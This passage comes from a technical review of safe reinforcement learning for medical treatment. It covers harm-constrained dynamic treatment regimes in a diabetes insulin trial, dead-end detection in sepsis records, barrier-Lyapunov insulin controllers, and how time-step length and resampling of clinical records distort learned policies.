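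The check can also overestimate harm. If the program chose the mild drug for everyone, the true harm in stage 2 would be only 2 per cent, and the check would have been stricter than necessary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that without the assumption the harm can be above or below the limit. Their example of a risk that violates the assumption is one measured by how many of the most toxic treatments the patient has received so far, as in the chemotherapy case.

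One of the paper's simulations breaks the assumption, because harm in the second stage depends on the earlier treatment. That harm is $1+A_2(2A_1+2)$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are +1 or −1 for the two treatments in each stage. The estimated harm still came out close to the limit of 1.4 when the rule was flexible enough to fit the data. This is probably because the simulated trial happened to give half the patients the riskier treatment in the first stage, and the limit on that stage allows it for a little under half. The average in the trial data was therefore close to the one the learned policy would produce.

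### What the diabetes trial found

Liu and colleagues applied the method to DURABLE, a trial in people with type 2 diabetes who were starting insulin on top of tablets. Patients were randomly assigned to take either one daily injection of long-acting insulin glargine or two daily injections of a mixed insulin for the first 24 weeks. Doctors measured HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months. Patients who did not get below 7 per cent were randomly assigned again to more intensive regimens, including basal-bolus therapy, which combines long-acting insulin with injections at meals, and a mixed insulin three times a day. The rest kept their first treatment.

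The analysis covered 579 patients from the second randomisation and 781 who kept their treatment. The researchers measured benefit as the fall in HbA1c over 48 weeks, and harm as a score based on the logarithm of the number of hypoglycaemic episodes, scaled to four weeks. (The description of the second stage uses "hyperglycemia", apparently by mistake.) They randomly split the patients into training and test halves 100 times. The table gives the median results in the test halves for five of the seven combinations of limits.

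| First-stage limit | Second-stage limit | Fall in HbA1c (points) | First-stage harm | Second-stage harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1.713 | 1.040 | 0.347 |
| 1.005 | none | 1.620 | 0.922 | 0.347 |
| 0.893 | none | 1.598 | 0.832 | 0.347 |
| 1.005 | 0.334 | 1.547 | 0.929 | 0.311 |
| 0.893 | 0.334 | 1.471 | 0.844 | 0.311 |

Without limits, the program put everyone on the twice-daily mix, then moved those who needed more treatment to the three-times-daily one. With a limit on the second stage, it moved them to basal-bolus therapy instead. With both limits at their tightest, the harm score fell by 19 per cent in the first stage and 10 per cent in the second, but patients' HbA1c improved by about a quarter of a point less.

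With a limit of 1.005 on the first stage alone, 50.7 per cent of patients started on the twice-daily mix, the more intensive insulin. The share was 63 per cent among patients with a starting HbA1c between 7 and 8, but 46 per cent among those between 9 and 10. It also fell as body mass index rose. Patients whose glucose had the furthest to fall were therefore less likely to get the stronger treatment. Liu and colleagues regard this as consistent with guidance to adapt intensive insulin to the patient's health.

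Every median harm score is within its limit, but any one policy could still exceed it. When the first-stage limit of 1.005 was combined with the second-stage limit, half of the 100 splits gave harm scores more than 0.102 away from the median of 0.929. If the scores are spread evenly around the median, about a quarter were above 1.03, which is over the first-stage limit. Some of this variation comes from measuring harm in a small test group rather than from the policies. But a clinic would use only one policy, and the results do not show that it would stay within the limit.

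Unlike most evidence in this field, this comes from a trial that assigned treatments at random, so the estimates do not depend on guesses about why doctors chose them. But it is a weak test of planning ahead. A simpler method that ignored how the first treatment affects later benefit did almost as well, with a fall in HbA1c of 1.527 compared with 1.547 in the fourth row of the table. Most patients never entered the second stage, so for them there was little to plan.

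The acute risk assumption is plausible here because the stages are long. Insulin injected in the first stage wears off within about a day, so nearly all the lows it causes occur within the same 24-week stage. If stages lasted one hour, the assumption would fail because insulin from one stage would still be acting in the next. Longer stages therefore make it safer to assume that the harm from each stage's treatment occurs within that stage, but the limit then applies to a six-month average, and a patient can have a very bad night without exceeding it.

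### One limit for the whole treatment

In the same year, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also published *Controlling Cumulative Adverse Risk in Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens*, which sets a single limit on the total harm from all stages. They put one multiplier on this total and solve the resulting Lagrangian either backwards, stage by stage, or for all stages at once. They apply this method to a two-stage diabetes trial as well.

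The single multiplier weights harm equally at every stage, so the solution can allow more harm where it brings the most benefit. In the DURABLE results, with the first-stage limit at 0.893, removing the second-stage limit lowered HbA1c by a further 0.127 points, with 0.036 more harm in that stage. With the second-stage limit in place, relaxing the first-stage limit from 0.893 to 1.005 lowered it by a further 0.076 points, with 0.085 more harm. The second stage gave roughly four times as much benefit per unit of harm. To the extent that the scores from the two stages can be added together, these results suggest that a cumulative limit would shift harm from the first stage to the second.

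Separate limits prevent that shift, which is useful when a patient can recover from moderate harm in each stage but not from all of it at once. A single limit suits damage that adds up whenever it occurs, such as heart damage from chemotherapy. In principle, a single limit also handles delayed harm better, because the program can also subtract the harm expected in stage 2 when it calculates the value of a stage 1 treatment. The kidney damage in the earlier example would then count against the strong drug. The program would still miss damage that appears after the last stage.

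Lei and Qu (2026), in *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, also limit harm over two stages together, and they allow harm in the second stage to depend on both treatments. For each type of harm $m$, measured as $Z_1^{(m)}$ and $Z_2^{(m)}$ in the two stages, the policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Z_1^{(m)}+Z_2^{(m)}\big]\le b_m$$

They recommend taking $b_m$ from clinical safety requirements. Where none exist, they set it 15 per cent below the average harm in the data. They used the method to choose among four classes of antidepressant for people with depression, and among four intensities of resuscitation for sepsis patients in MIMIC-III.

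Allowing for delayed harm leaves far fewer usable patients, because estimating the harm from a sequence of treatments by weighting requires patients who received the whole sequence. With four equally common treatments at each stage, one patient in four matches a rule at one stage and one in 16 matches it at two stages. With two equally common treatments at each of ten stages, one in 1,024 matches at all ten. The acute risk assumption avoids this loss for the harm limits because patients have to match only at the current stage, which is a large part of its appeal in trials with a few hundred patients.

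Lei and Qu's method maximises a chosen quantile of the benefit rather than the average, so it can concentrate on, for example, the patients who respond worst to antidepressants. But its limits on harm are still averages over all patients. Suppose half the patients are frail, with an average harm score of 0.30, and half are robust, with an average of 0.10. The overall average is 0.20, so the limit is 0.17. A policy that raises the frail patients' average to 0.32 and lowers the robust patients' to 0.02 meets the limit exactly, but leaves the frail patients worse off than before.

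## How can a policy avoid states from which harm can no longer be prevented?

A limit on total harm counts each injury when it occurs, but the decision that made the injury unavoidable may have come hours earlier, as happens when insulin doses accumulate. To stay safe for a whole course of treatment, a policy has to keep the patient in states from which harm can still be avoided. Some states that look safe now do not meet this condition.

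### Working backwards from harm

Suppose a patient with sepsis can be in one of five states, and a program can give either fluid or a vasopressor. The example is invented and leaves out chance.

| State | Next state after fluid | Next state after a vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Low blood pressure | 3 | 1 |
| 3. Fluid in the tissues, oxygen normal | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Fluid in the lungs, oxygen still acceptable | 5 | 5 |
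| 5. Lung failure | 5 | 5 |

Only state 5 counts as unsafe. To find the recoverable states, start with all the safe ones and repeatedly remove those that have no way of staying in the set:

$$K_0=\{\text{safe states}\},\qquad K_{n+1}=\{s\in K_n:\text{some treatment leads only to states in }K_n\}$$

The first set, $K_0$, contains states 1 to 4, which all look safe. Both treatments take state 4 to lung failure, so $K_1$ contains only states 1, 2 and 3. Both treatments take state 3 to state 4, which is no longer in the set, so $K_2$ contains states 1 and 2. State 2 stays because a vasopressor leads to state 1. Another round removes nothing, so the calculation stops, and only states 1 and 2 are recoverable.

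Each round checks one step further ahead. A program that checks only the next state would accept giving fluid to a patient with low blood pressure, because state 3 looks safe. A program that checks two steps ahead would accept it too, because the patient doesn't reach lung failure until the third step.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) makes the same distinction between the safe set and the largest feasible set inside it. A set is *forward invariant* under a policy if every patient who starts in it stays in it. States 1 and 2 form such a set under a policy that gives vasopressors for low blood pressure, but no policy makes the set of states 1 to 4 forward invariant.

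Wachi and colleagues point out that where a mistake can be irreversible, a program cannot eventually get from every state to every other, although ordinary learning algorithms often assume it can. They describe an older method that always keeps open a way back to the safe starting state.

The calculation is too strict when outcomes are random, so a usable method has to work with probabilities. If every treatment carries even a one-in-a-million risk of lung failure, no treatment leads only to safe states, and the first round removes all of them.

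### Dead-end Discovery

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) introduced Dead-end Discovery, a method that looks for treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment. A *dead-end* is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. A *rescue state* is one from which the patient is certain to recover if given the right treatment at every later step.

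The method trains two learners on the same records. One receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step. The other receives +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither uses discounting.

For the first learner, a trajectory is worth −1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so the average over many trajectories is the negative of the probability of death. The learner maximises this average, which minimises the probability of death. Its value $Q_D(s,a)$ is therefore the negative of the *minimum* probability of death after treatment $a$ in state $s$, assuming the best possible treatment from then on. Discounting would make this interpretation wrong. With a discount factor of 0.95, certain death 20 steps away would have a value of −0.36 and look like a 36 per cent risk.

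Fatemi and colleagues prove that the minimum risk has three parts:

$$-Q_D(s,a)=P_D+F_D+M_D$$

Here, $P_D$ is the chance that the treatment leads to a dead-end, and $F_D$ is the chance that the patient dies at once. $M_D$ is the chance that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best care.

Suppose a treatment leads to a dead-end in 50 per cent of cases and to immediate death in 10 per cent. In the other 40 per cent, patients reach a state from which half die even with the best care. The minimum risk is $0.5+0.1+0.4\times0.5=0.8$, so $Q_D=-0.8$.

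A policy may give a treatment with probability at most $1+Q_D$, which is 20 per cent in this example. Fatemi and colleagues chose this cap to satisfy what they call a security condition. This requires that if a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability $\lambda$ or more, the policy must choose it with probability at most $1-\lambda$. Since $M_D$ cannot be negative, $-Q_D$ is at least $P_D+F_D$, so the cap is at least as strict as the condition requires. In the example $\lambda$ is 0.6, so the condition alone would allow the treatment 40 per cent of the time. At the stricter cap of 20 per cent, the treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death for 12 per cent of patients in this state, compared with 60 per cent if everyone received it.

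No doctor would want even the 12 per cent if there were a better treatment. If an alternative has a minimum risk of 10 per cent, giving it to everyone loses 10 per cent of patients, while a policy that uses the dangerous treatment up to its cap loses $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.1$, or 24 per cent. The cap can also be impossible to obey. If the only two treatments both have a value of −0.6, each has a cap of 40 per cent, and a fifth of patients are left with no permitted treatment. In a dead-end every cap is zero, so no treatment is permitted at all. The values are therefore more useful as warnings to a clinician than as a rule for choosing treatments, and Fatemi and colleagues use them that way.

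The second learner estimates the highest possible chance of recovery, $Q_R$. In theory, if every stay ends in death or recovery, $Q_R$ equals $1+Q_D$ and adds no information. In practice, the two networks make different errors, so the method raises a flag only when both values are poor.

This approach requires fewer accurate values than searching for the best treatment, which needs them along every course the patient might follow. Every state that follows a dead-end is another dead-end or death, so a program can learn that a dead-end is worth −1 without estimating the value of any other kind of state. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the cap still works if the values of dead-ends are exact and the remaining values meet looser conditions.

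### What it found in sepsis patients

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. The records had 44 measurements, four-hour steps and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. One network condensed each patient's history into a state, and two more estimated $Q_D$ and $Q_R$. The results come from 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, none of whom were used in training.

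A treatment gets a red flag if $Q_D$ is at most −0.25 and $Q_R$ is at most 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. The method flags a state by applying the same thresholds to the median value of the 25 treatments. The table shows the percentage of red flags among patients whose records were long enough.

| Hours before the end of the record | Treatments given, patients who died | Treatments given, survivors | States, patients who died | States, survivors |
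|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 12.8 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 13.4 | 0.6 | 17.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.3 |

From the second row, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that 12 per cent of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. The rate is much lower among survivors, but there are far more of them. If every test patient had a record of at least 24 hours, there would be about 34 flagged treatments among those who died and 16 among survivors at these rates. About one red flag in three would then be for a patient who recovered, and the method would miss almost nine in ten of those who died.

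The flags don't show that the treatments did harm. A flag means that the patient's outlook after the treatment was poor, but it may have been just as poor after any other treatment. At 24 hours, the typical treatment was also bad enough to raise a flag in 10.6 per cent of patients who died. From 12 hours onwards, states raised flags more often than treatments did, so in at least some cases the clinicians chose a treatment that looked safer than the typical one.

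Comparing treatments for the same patient gives better evidence of harm. Fatemi and colleagues aligned data from 151 patients at each patient's first red or yellow flag. On average, the treatment given had a clearly worse estimated value than the fifth-best of the 25 options, which suggests that better treatments were available. Values and SOFA scores were similar for patients who died and those who survived until the flag, and diverged only afterwards. Slightly more than half of the 151 survived, so a first flag does not mean that death is certain.

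The claim of 4 to 8 hours of warning comes from the same comparison, in which the estimated values began to worsen one or two four-hour steps before the first flag. Some worsening before a flag is guaranteed, because falling values trigger it. Fatemi and colleagues describe the method as detecting deterioration 4 to 8 hours ahead of clinical interventions, but they also report that vasopressor and fluid doses rose steeply at the same turning point, so the clinicians may already have noticed the deterioration.

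### Are the flagged patients really beyond saving?

By definition, a dead-end has a value of −1, but a value of −0.25 is enough to raise a red flag. Taken literally, that means a flagged patient has up to a 75 per cent chance of recovery. In a small grid world where Fatemi and colleagues knew the location of every dead-end, thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most dead-ends from other states. In sepsis they had to choose much weaker thresholds to balance missed deaths against false alarms, so the theorem about dead-ends has little bearing on the patients who are flagged.

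Several features of the training keep the values from being true probabilities. Learners of this kind tend to overestimate how good outcomes can be, which hides danger. If a dead-end's learned value reaches only −0.5, a treatment that always leads there is capped at 50 per cent when it should be capped at zero. Because deaths are rare, the researchers also added two to every 62 ordinary training steps. This oversampling pushes the estimated risks up. Judging a state by its median treatment protects against large errors in a few values, but it can flag a patient whom one unusual treatment would save.

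Severity of illness is harder to deal with. *medR* (2026), which describes a way to design rewards for clinical records, points out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment, while a very sick one may die despite the best care. A program that learns from deaths can therefore attribute them to the treatment when the illness caused them, as happened with the policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In *medR*'s experiments, a policy trained only on mortality had the lowest estimated return in both sepsis and ventilation.

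Dead-end Discovery avoids the error only if its state includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's chances. The two groups were similar before the first flag, which is somewhat reassuring, but two patients with the same SOFA score can differ in ways that a doctor sees at the bedside and the database doesn't record. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not settle the causal question or test the method at another hospital.

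Third, whether a state is a dead-end depends on the treatments available. In the five-state example, state 3 would be recoverable if a diuretic, which makes the body get rid of fluid, could take a patient back to state 1. The sepsis program considers only fluid and vasopressors, so it could mistake a patient who needs surgery or a different antibiotic for one whom nothing can save. It also learns only from what doctors did. If they stopped treating every patient with a certain pattern of organ failure, the records would show that such patients always die.

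*Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality* cites a French study in which 52 per cent of patients who died in intensive care had had treatment withheld or withdrawn. Fatemi and colleagues count a patient's last record as the death, even if that is when doctors disconnected life support. In one of their cases, the estimated values dropped sharply in the same four hours in which a nurse first wrote of a possible move to comfort care. They read the notes as confirming that dead-ends exist. They may be right, since the patient's blood pressure had also fallen, but the notes are equally consistent with a death that followed a decision to stop treatment.

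One check would be to repeat the analysis without the patients whose treatment was withdrawn. *Predicting 30-day mortality in intensive care unit patients* did this for a model that predicts death after stroke and obtained similar estimates. The check matters because if doctors used the flags to decide when to stop treatment, the new records would seem to confirm the flags. Fatemi and colleagues warn against denying a patient treatment based on the flags alone.

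### Later versions

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, look at the worst outcomes where the original method looks at the average. Their program learns the whole distribution of possible totals, $Z_D$, and averages only its worst share $\alpha$. This tail average, written $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, can never be higher than the ordinary average, so

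$$-\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_D)\;\ge\;-Q_D\;\ge\;P_D+F_D$$

and a cap of $1+\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_D)$ still meets the security condition. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the program more cautious.

Killian and colleagues tested the new method on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, 836 of whom died, using hourly steps. It raised its first flag 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. It also flagged survivors earlier, by a similar margin, so part of the extra warning comes from flagging all patients more readily. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a fairer measure because it covers every possible threshold. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating patients who die from those who survive. Killian and colleagues also tested each of their two changes separately. The penalty in the table is conservative Q-learning, which GLUCOSE also uses to avoid unfamiliar doses.

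| | Learns the average | Learns the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| With penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

The penalty alone achieves most of the gain, and adding the distribution brings only another 0.02. This makes sense because every course of treatment ends in either 0 or −1. If the probability of death is $p$, the exact tail average is $-\min(1,\,p/\alpha)$, so the distribution contains no information that the average lacks. With $\alpha=0.1$, any treatment with a risk of death of 10 per cent or more would score the same as certain death. The extra 0.02 probably comes from how the network learns.

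Both methods treat death as the only bad outcome, so neither would flag a drug that saves a patient's life but destroys the kidneys. Some antimicrobial drugs for sepsis carry this risk. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) extends the idea to eight terminal outcomes, including death, dialysis and septic shock. Its program estimates the risk of every outcome for each drug that can harm the kidneys. It keeps separate values for benefit and safety, so a doctor can see why it advises against a drug, and it warns when a patient's state crosses a safety threshold.

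The program's AUC was 0.852 for death in intensive care, 0.923 for dialysis and 0.843 for septic shock. These scores show that it can identify patients at high risk of these outcomes, but not that withholding a drug would keep a patient off dialysis, since doctors choose these drugs partly according to how sick the patient is and how well the kidneys work. Treating dialysis as terminal is a modelling choice. Many patients come off it, so it is a serious harm but often not a dead-end.

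### Barrier and Lyapunov conditions

Control engineers address the same problem by starting with a model of how the patient responds and requiring every treatment to satisfy an inequality that keeps the patient in a safe set. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) combines two such conditions with reinforcement learning.

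The first uses a *barrier function* $h$, which is positive in safe states, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. At every step the treatment must satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the patient's state and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose $h$ is glucose minus 70 and $\eta$ is 0.2. At 130 mg/dL, $h$ is 60, so the next reading must be at least 118. At 90 it must be at least 86. Each step may use up only a fifth of the remaining distance, so glucose can approach 70 but never cross it.

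The guarantee holds only if a treatment that satisfies the inequality is always available. If a patient whose glucose is 75 has a lot of active insulin, even a dose of zero may be too high. Zhao and colleagues' definition therefore requires every safe state to have a treatment that satisfies the inequality. Glucose minus 70 does not meet this requirement if the patient's insulin can accumulate. A better barrier is $h=G-S\,I-70$, where $G-S\,I$ is the projected glucose level from the last section. It becomes negative as soon as the patient has too much active insulin, so the states where it is positive are roughly the recoverable ones.

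A barrier against lows does nothing for a patient whose glucose stays at 280. The second condition pulls the patient towards a target. It uses a *Lyapunov function* $L$, which is zero at the target and grows with distance from it, and requires

$$L(x_{t+1})\le(1-\beta)\,L(x_t)$$

Zhao and colleagues define $L$ as the expected discounted sum of future distances from the target, so a program can learn it in the same way as a total reward. With $\beta=0.1$, $L$ must shrink by at least 10 per cent at every step, which leaves at most 35 per cent after ten steps.

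The barrier and Lyapunov conditions can conflict. A patient with high glucose and a lot of active insulin needs more insulin to return to the target quickly, but the barrier condition rules this out. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues add a backup controller that treats the barrier condition as a strict requirement and the Lyapunov condition only as a goal. On two simulated control tasks, neither of them medical, their program broke safety limits less often than the methods they compared it with.

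In theory, a barrier is stricter than a CMDP because it applies at every step rather than to an average over patients. But during training, the program learns to satisfy both conditions through multipliers and growing penalties on violations in a sample of past steps, so the finished policy satisfies them only as far as that training succeeded. Kushwaha and Biron list open problems, including learned functions that no longer satisfy the conditions when circumstances change, and states in which no action is permitted.

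### Safe on average or safe at every step?

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for insulin dosing. The study used ten virtual adults in Simglucose, a Python version of the UVA/Padova simulator. Meal times varied randomly by up to an hour, and meal sizes by up to 20 grams of carbohydrate. Each training episode covered three days in one-minute steps, and training stopped after 100 episodes.

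The Lagrangian learner uses multipliers to keep three averages under limits. Glucose may be below 90 mg/dL at most 5 per cent of the time and above 140 at most 20 per cent. The third limit concerns insulin on board above 6 units by day or 3 at night. The barrier-Lyapunov learner has barriers at 90 and 140, which should hold at every step, and a Lyapunov function based on the distance from 120. The researchers also tested the Yale protocol, a set of rules for insulin infusions, and a learner with no safety terms.

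In the results reported for one patient over three days, the Lagrangian learner kept glucose in the standard range of 70 to 180 for 89.2 per cent of the time and the barrier-Lyapunov learner for 89.8 per cent, and neither let it fall below 70. The learner without safety terms had almost the same time in range, 88.9 per cent, but spent 6.4 per cent of the time below 70, above the American Diabetes Association's ceiling of 4 per cent. The Yale protocol kept glucose in range for 74.5 per cent of the time and below 70 for 1.1 per cent.

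For all ten patients, they report only the narrower range. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100.

| Controller | Between 90 and 140 (%) | Below 90 (%) | Above 140 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale protocol | 27.5 | 12.4 | 60.1 |
| No safety terms | 42.7 | 15.6 | 41.7 |
| Lagrangian | 39.0 | 7.5 | 53.5 |
| Barrier-Lyapunov | 40.1 | 3.6 | 56.3 |

Patients spent about half as much time below 90 with the barrier-Lyapunov learner as with the Lagrangian one, and slightly more time between 90 and 140. Time below 90 also varied much less across the ten patients, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, against 6.7 for the Lagrangian learner (5.9 in another passage of the paper).

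Neither learner reliably enforced its constraints. The Lagrangian one exceeded its limits on both low and high glucose, and the high-glucose limit by a wide margin. With the other, glucose was outside the barriers about 60 per cent of the time, mostly on the high side. Injected insulin acts too slowly to stop glucose from passing 140 after a large meal, so no policy can satisfy the upper barrier, and in practice it was a target rather than a guarantee. Time below 90 also does not measure hypoglycaemia, which begins below 70. Baldisseri and colleagues say the other nine adults did about as well as the first, but they give no figures for the group's time below 70.

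The comparison does not show that the barrier alone caused the difference. The two programs use different underlying learning methods, and the Lagrangian program also applies a safety correction at each step while it runs, so it does more than limit averages. The Yale protocol is a weak baseline because hospitals use it for intravenous insulin, not for people eating meals at home.

### What the guarantees assume about the patient

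A barrier guarantee is only as good as the prediction of the next state. Suppose the model overestimates the next glucose reading by up to $\varepsilon$. The true reading then satisfies only

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x_t)-\varepsilon$$

and in the worst case $h$ settles at $-\varepsilon/\eta$. With a barrier at 90, $\eta=0.1$ and an error of 2 mg/dL per step, glucose could settle at 70. Making $\eta$ smaller for the sake of caution increases the effect of a steady error. Baldisseri and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for their learner, but it holds for the expected value, so some patients could fall further.

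Their model of the patient is linear and predicts one minute ahead. Insulin injected under the skin has hardly any effect on glucose within a minute, so the model predicts nearly the same glucose after a small dose as after a dangerous one, and a barrier on glucose barely distinguishes them. The program has to learn about later harm from the reward and the Lyapunov function, which cover a longer period. Their discount factor is 0.99 per minute, though, so low glucose four hours after the dose counts only 9 per cent as much as an immediate low. A barrier on projected glucose would respond to the dose at once, but it would need a good estimate of each patient's insulin sensitivity.

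To allow for an imperfect model, Zhao and colleagues assume that part of it is known and learn the rest from data. During training they use the best estimate of the unknown part, with no margin for its uncertainty. Their proof of stability also assumes that the system settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. That assumption is reasonable for a robot arm, but not for a patient who may die or be left with permanent organ damage.

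The Lagrangian learner needs no formula for the patient, but its averages come from a simulator, so they hold for real patients only if the simulator resembles them. Dead-end Discovery uses neither a formula nor a simulator, but it assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant and that new patients will respond as earlier ones did. It also estimates risk as if every later treatment will be the best one, so it underestimates the risk for patients whose care falls short of that.

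## How can a patient be kept safe between one check and the next?

A program applies a barrier or a dead-end warning once per step, and in sepsis studies a step usually lasts four hours. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure must stay at or above 65 mm Hg, and it changes as follows.

| Time | 08:00 | 09:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | 75 | 52 | 63 | 74 | 74 |

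The patient spent nearly two hours below the limit, but a program that receives only the readings at 08:00 and 12:00 records no violation. Many sepsis programs instead average the readings in each four-hour block. The first four readings average 66, so these programs also record no violation.

In intensive care, a monitor would probably sound an alarm at 52, and a nurse would act regardless of what the program recommended. Lactate is harder to follow because each measurement requires a blood sample. It could rise well above 4 mmol/L and fall again before the next sample without anyone knowing.

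The length of the time step also changes what a constraint means. A limit of two unsafe steps allows two hours of danger with one-hour steps and eight hours with four-hour steps. A discount factor of 0.99 per step also reduces the weight of late harm more slowly when the steps are longer. Anyone who changes the step length therefore has to reset both the limit and the discount factor.

### The same sepsis records in steps of one to eight hours

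*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis studies, 11 of which used four-hour steps, a choice the AI Clinician made popular. To test how much step length matters, Sun and Tang took 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, in which 5.9 per cent of patients died, and made four versions of the records, with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. They scaled the fluid doses to the step length and trained policies in the same way on each version. The learning method considers only treatments that clinicians were reasonably likely to give to a patient in a given state.

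A policy that decides every hour and one that decides every eight hours would normally be tested on different data, so Sun and Tang tested every policy on all four versions of the records. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour records, they repeated each of its treatments four times. Four-hour records give a one-hour policy only one patient state per four-hour block, so they applied its first choice to the whole block.

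The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, and the tests used no discounting, so the estimated values can be read as survival percentages. The clinicians' figure was 94.1. The table gives the estimates for the more stable of two versions of the learning method.

| Test records cut into | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour steps | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
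| 2-hour steps | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
| 4-hour steps | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| 8-hour steps | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies performed best overall and were the most stable. The evidence is weak, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in every row of the table. On one-hour records, for example, the interval is 94.1 to 98.0 for the two-hour policy and 91.6 to 96.4 for the eight-hour policy. The estimates give most weight to patients whose real treatment resembled the policy's choices, and there were few of them. The first figure is based on the equivalent of about 48 patients, so one death shifts it by about two points. The highest figure, 97.6, is based on the equivalent of about 26.

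The study does not show whether longer steps make treatment less safe, because it measured only survival and did not count dangerous readings between decisions. However, the error of the network that summarises each patient and predicts the next observation rose from 0.23 with one-hour steps to 0.44 with eight-hour steps. A program that acts rarely therefore predicts less accurately what state the patient will be in when it can next act.

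### Averaging can put the effect before the cause

Averaging can also corrupt what the program learns about a treatment. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* examines this in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. Clinicians reacted quickly, raising the infusion a median of 14 minutes after a high reading and cutting it a median of 8 minutes after a low one.

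Suppose a patient's glucose averages 120 mg/dL from 08:00 to 10:00. At 10:10 it reads 250, and at 10:24 a nurse increases the insulin. When researchers divide records into two-hour blocks, they commonly pair the treatment in each block with the measurements from the block before, so that the program cannot use readings taken after the treatment began. The processed record then shows a nurse increasing insulin at a glucose of 120, and glucose rising afterward. A program could learn that extra insulin is harmless at 120.

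This reversal affected more than 70 per cent of such pairs, and the share grew with the length of the block. This is roughly what we would expect from the delays. If readings fall at random within a block, a response 14 minutes later lands in the same one-hour block 77 per cent of the time and in the same four-hour block 94 per cent. Averaging also hid many high and low readings and merged separate dose changes.

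### A simulated trial of resampled records

The same study tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, with 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. The researchers altered the simulator so that a program could change the insulin infusion only after a random wait of between ten minutes and two hours. They used a competent but imperfect policy to generate the training data. They then trained three learning methods on these data with the true timings, and on copies divided into steps of ten minutes, two hours and four hours. One method copies the recorded doses, while the other two search for better doses that stay close to the recorded ones.

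Both methods that look for better doses clearly outperformed the policy that generated the data when they used the true timings, but no method did with two-hour or four-hour steps. When trained on four-hour steps, all three methods did worse than that policy, and their rewards were up to 60 per cent lower than with the true timings.

Retrospective evaluation on the averaged records hid the problem, predicting 1.5 to 3 times the reward that the programs went on to achieve. This is worrying because, of the 50 studies the researchers reviewed that trained programs on health records, 43 had resampled the data into fixed steps and 45 had evaluated their policies only retrospectively.

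The ten-minute copies involved no averaging, and retrospective estimates based on them were fairly accurate. However, they presented a dose held for two hours as twelve separate decisions, so a program learned as if it could correct the dose every ten minutes. At the simulator's highest infusion rate, 0.5 units a minute, a patient receives 5 units of insulin in ten minutes and 60 in two hours. A rate that is reasonable for a short wait can therefore be very dangerous for a long one. These programs also did worse than expected when they could act every ten minutes. The researchers suspect that small errors accumulate over the larger number of decisions.

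Safety probably suffered too, but the trial had no explicit safety constraint and did not report time below 70 mg/dL. Its closest measure of safety was the share of episodes that ended early because glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL. When the copying method trained on two-hour or four-hour steps, nearly all its episodes ended this way. The other two methods had fewer early endings, but their rates also tended to be highest with these longer steps.

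The loss of reward is a weaker sign of danger, because the reward multiplies positive scores by ten. A step at ideal glucose earns 51 points, while a step at 50 mg/dL loses only about 10. Part of the 60 per cent loss could therefore reflect time at mildly high glucose.

Two features of the design may also exaggerate or distort the effect of averaging. First, the programs trained on four-hour steps never ran in a setting where decisions came every four hours, so the trial partly measures a mismatch between training and use. Second, the discount factor was 0.99 per step, regardless of step length. Over four hours, the discount is 0.99 for a program with four-hour steps but 0.79 for one with the true timings, so the programs planned over different periods.

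The remedy the researchers recommend is to keep the true timings and discount by the actual wait:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

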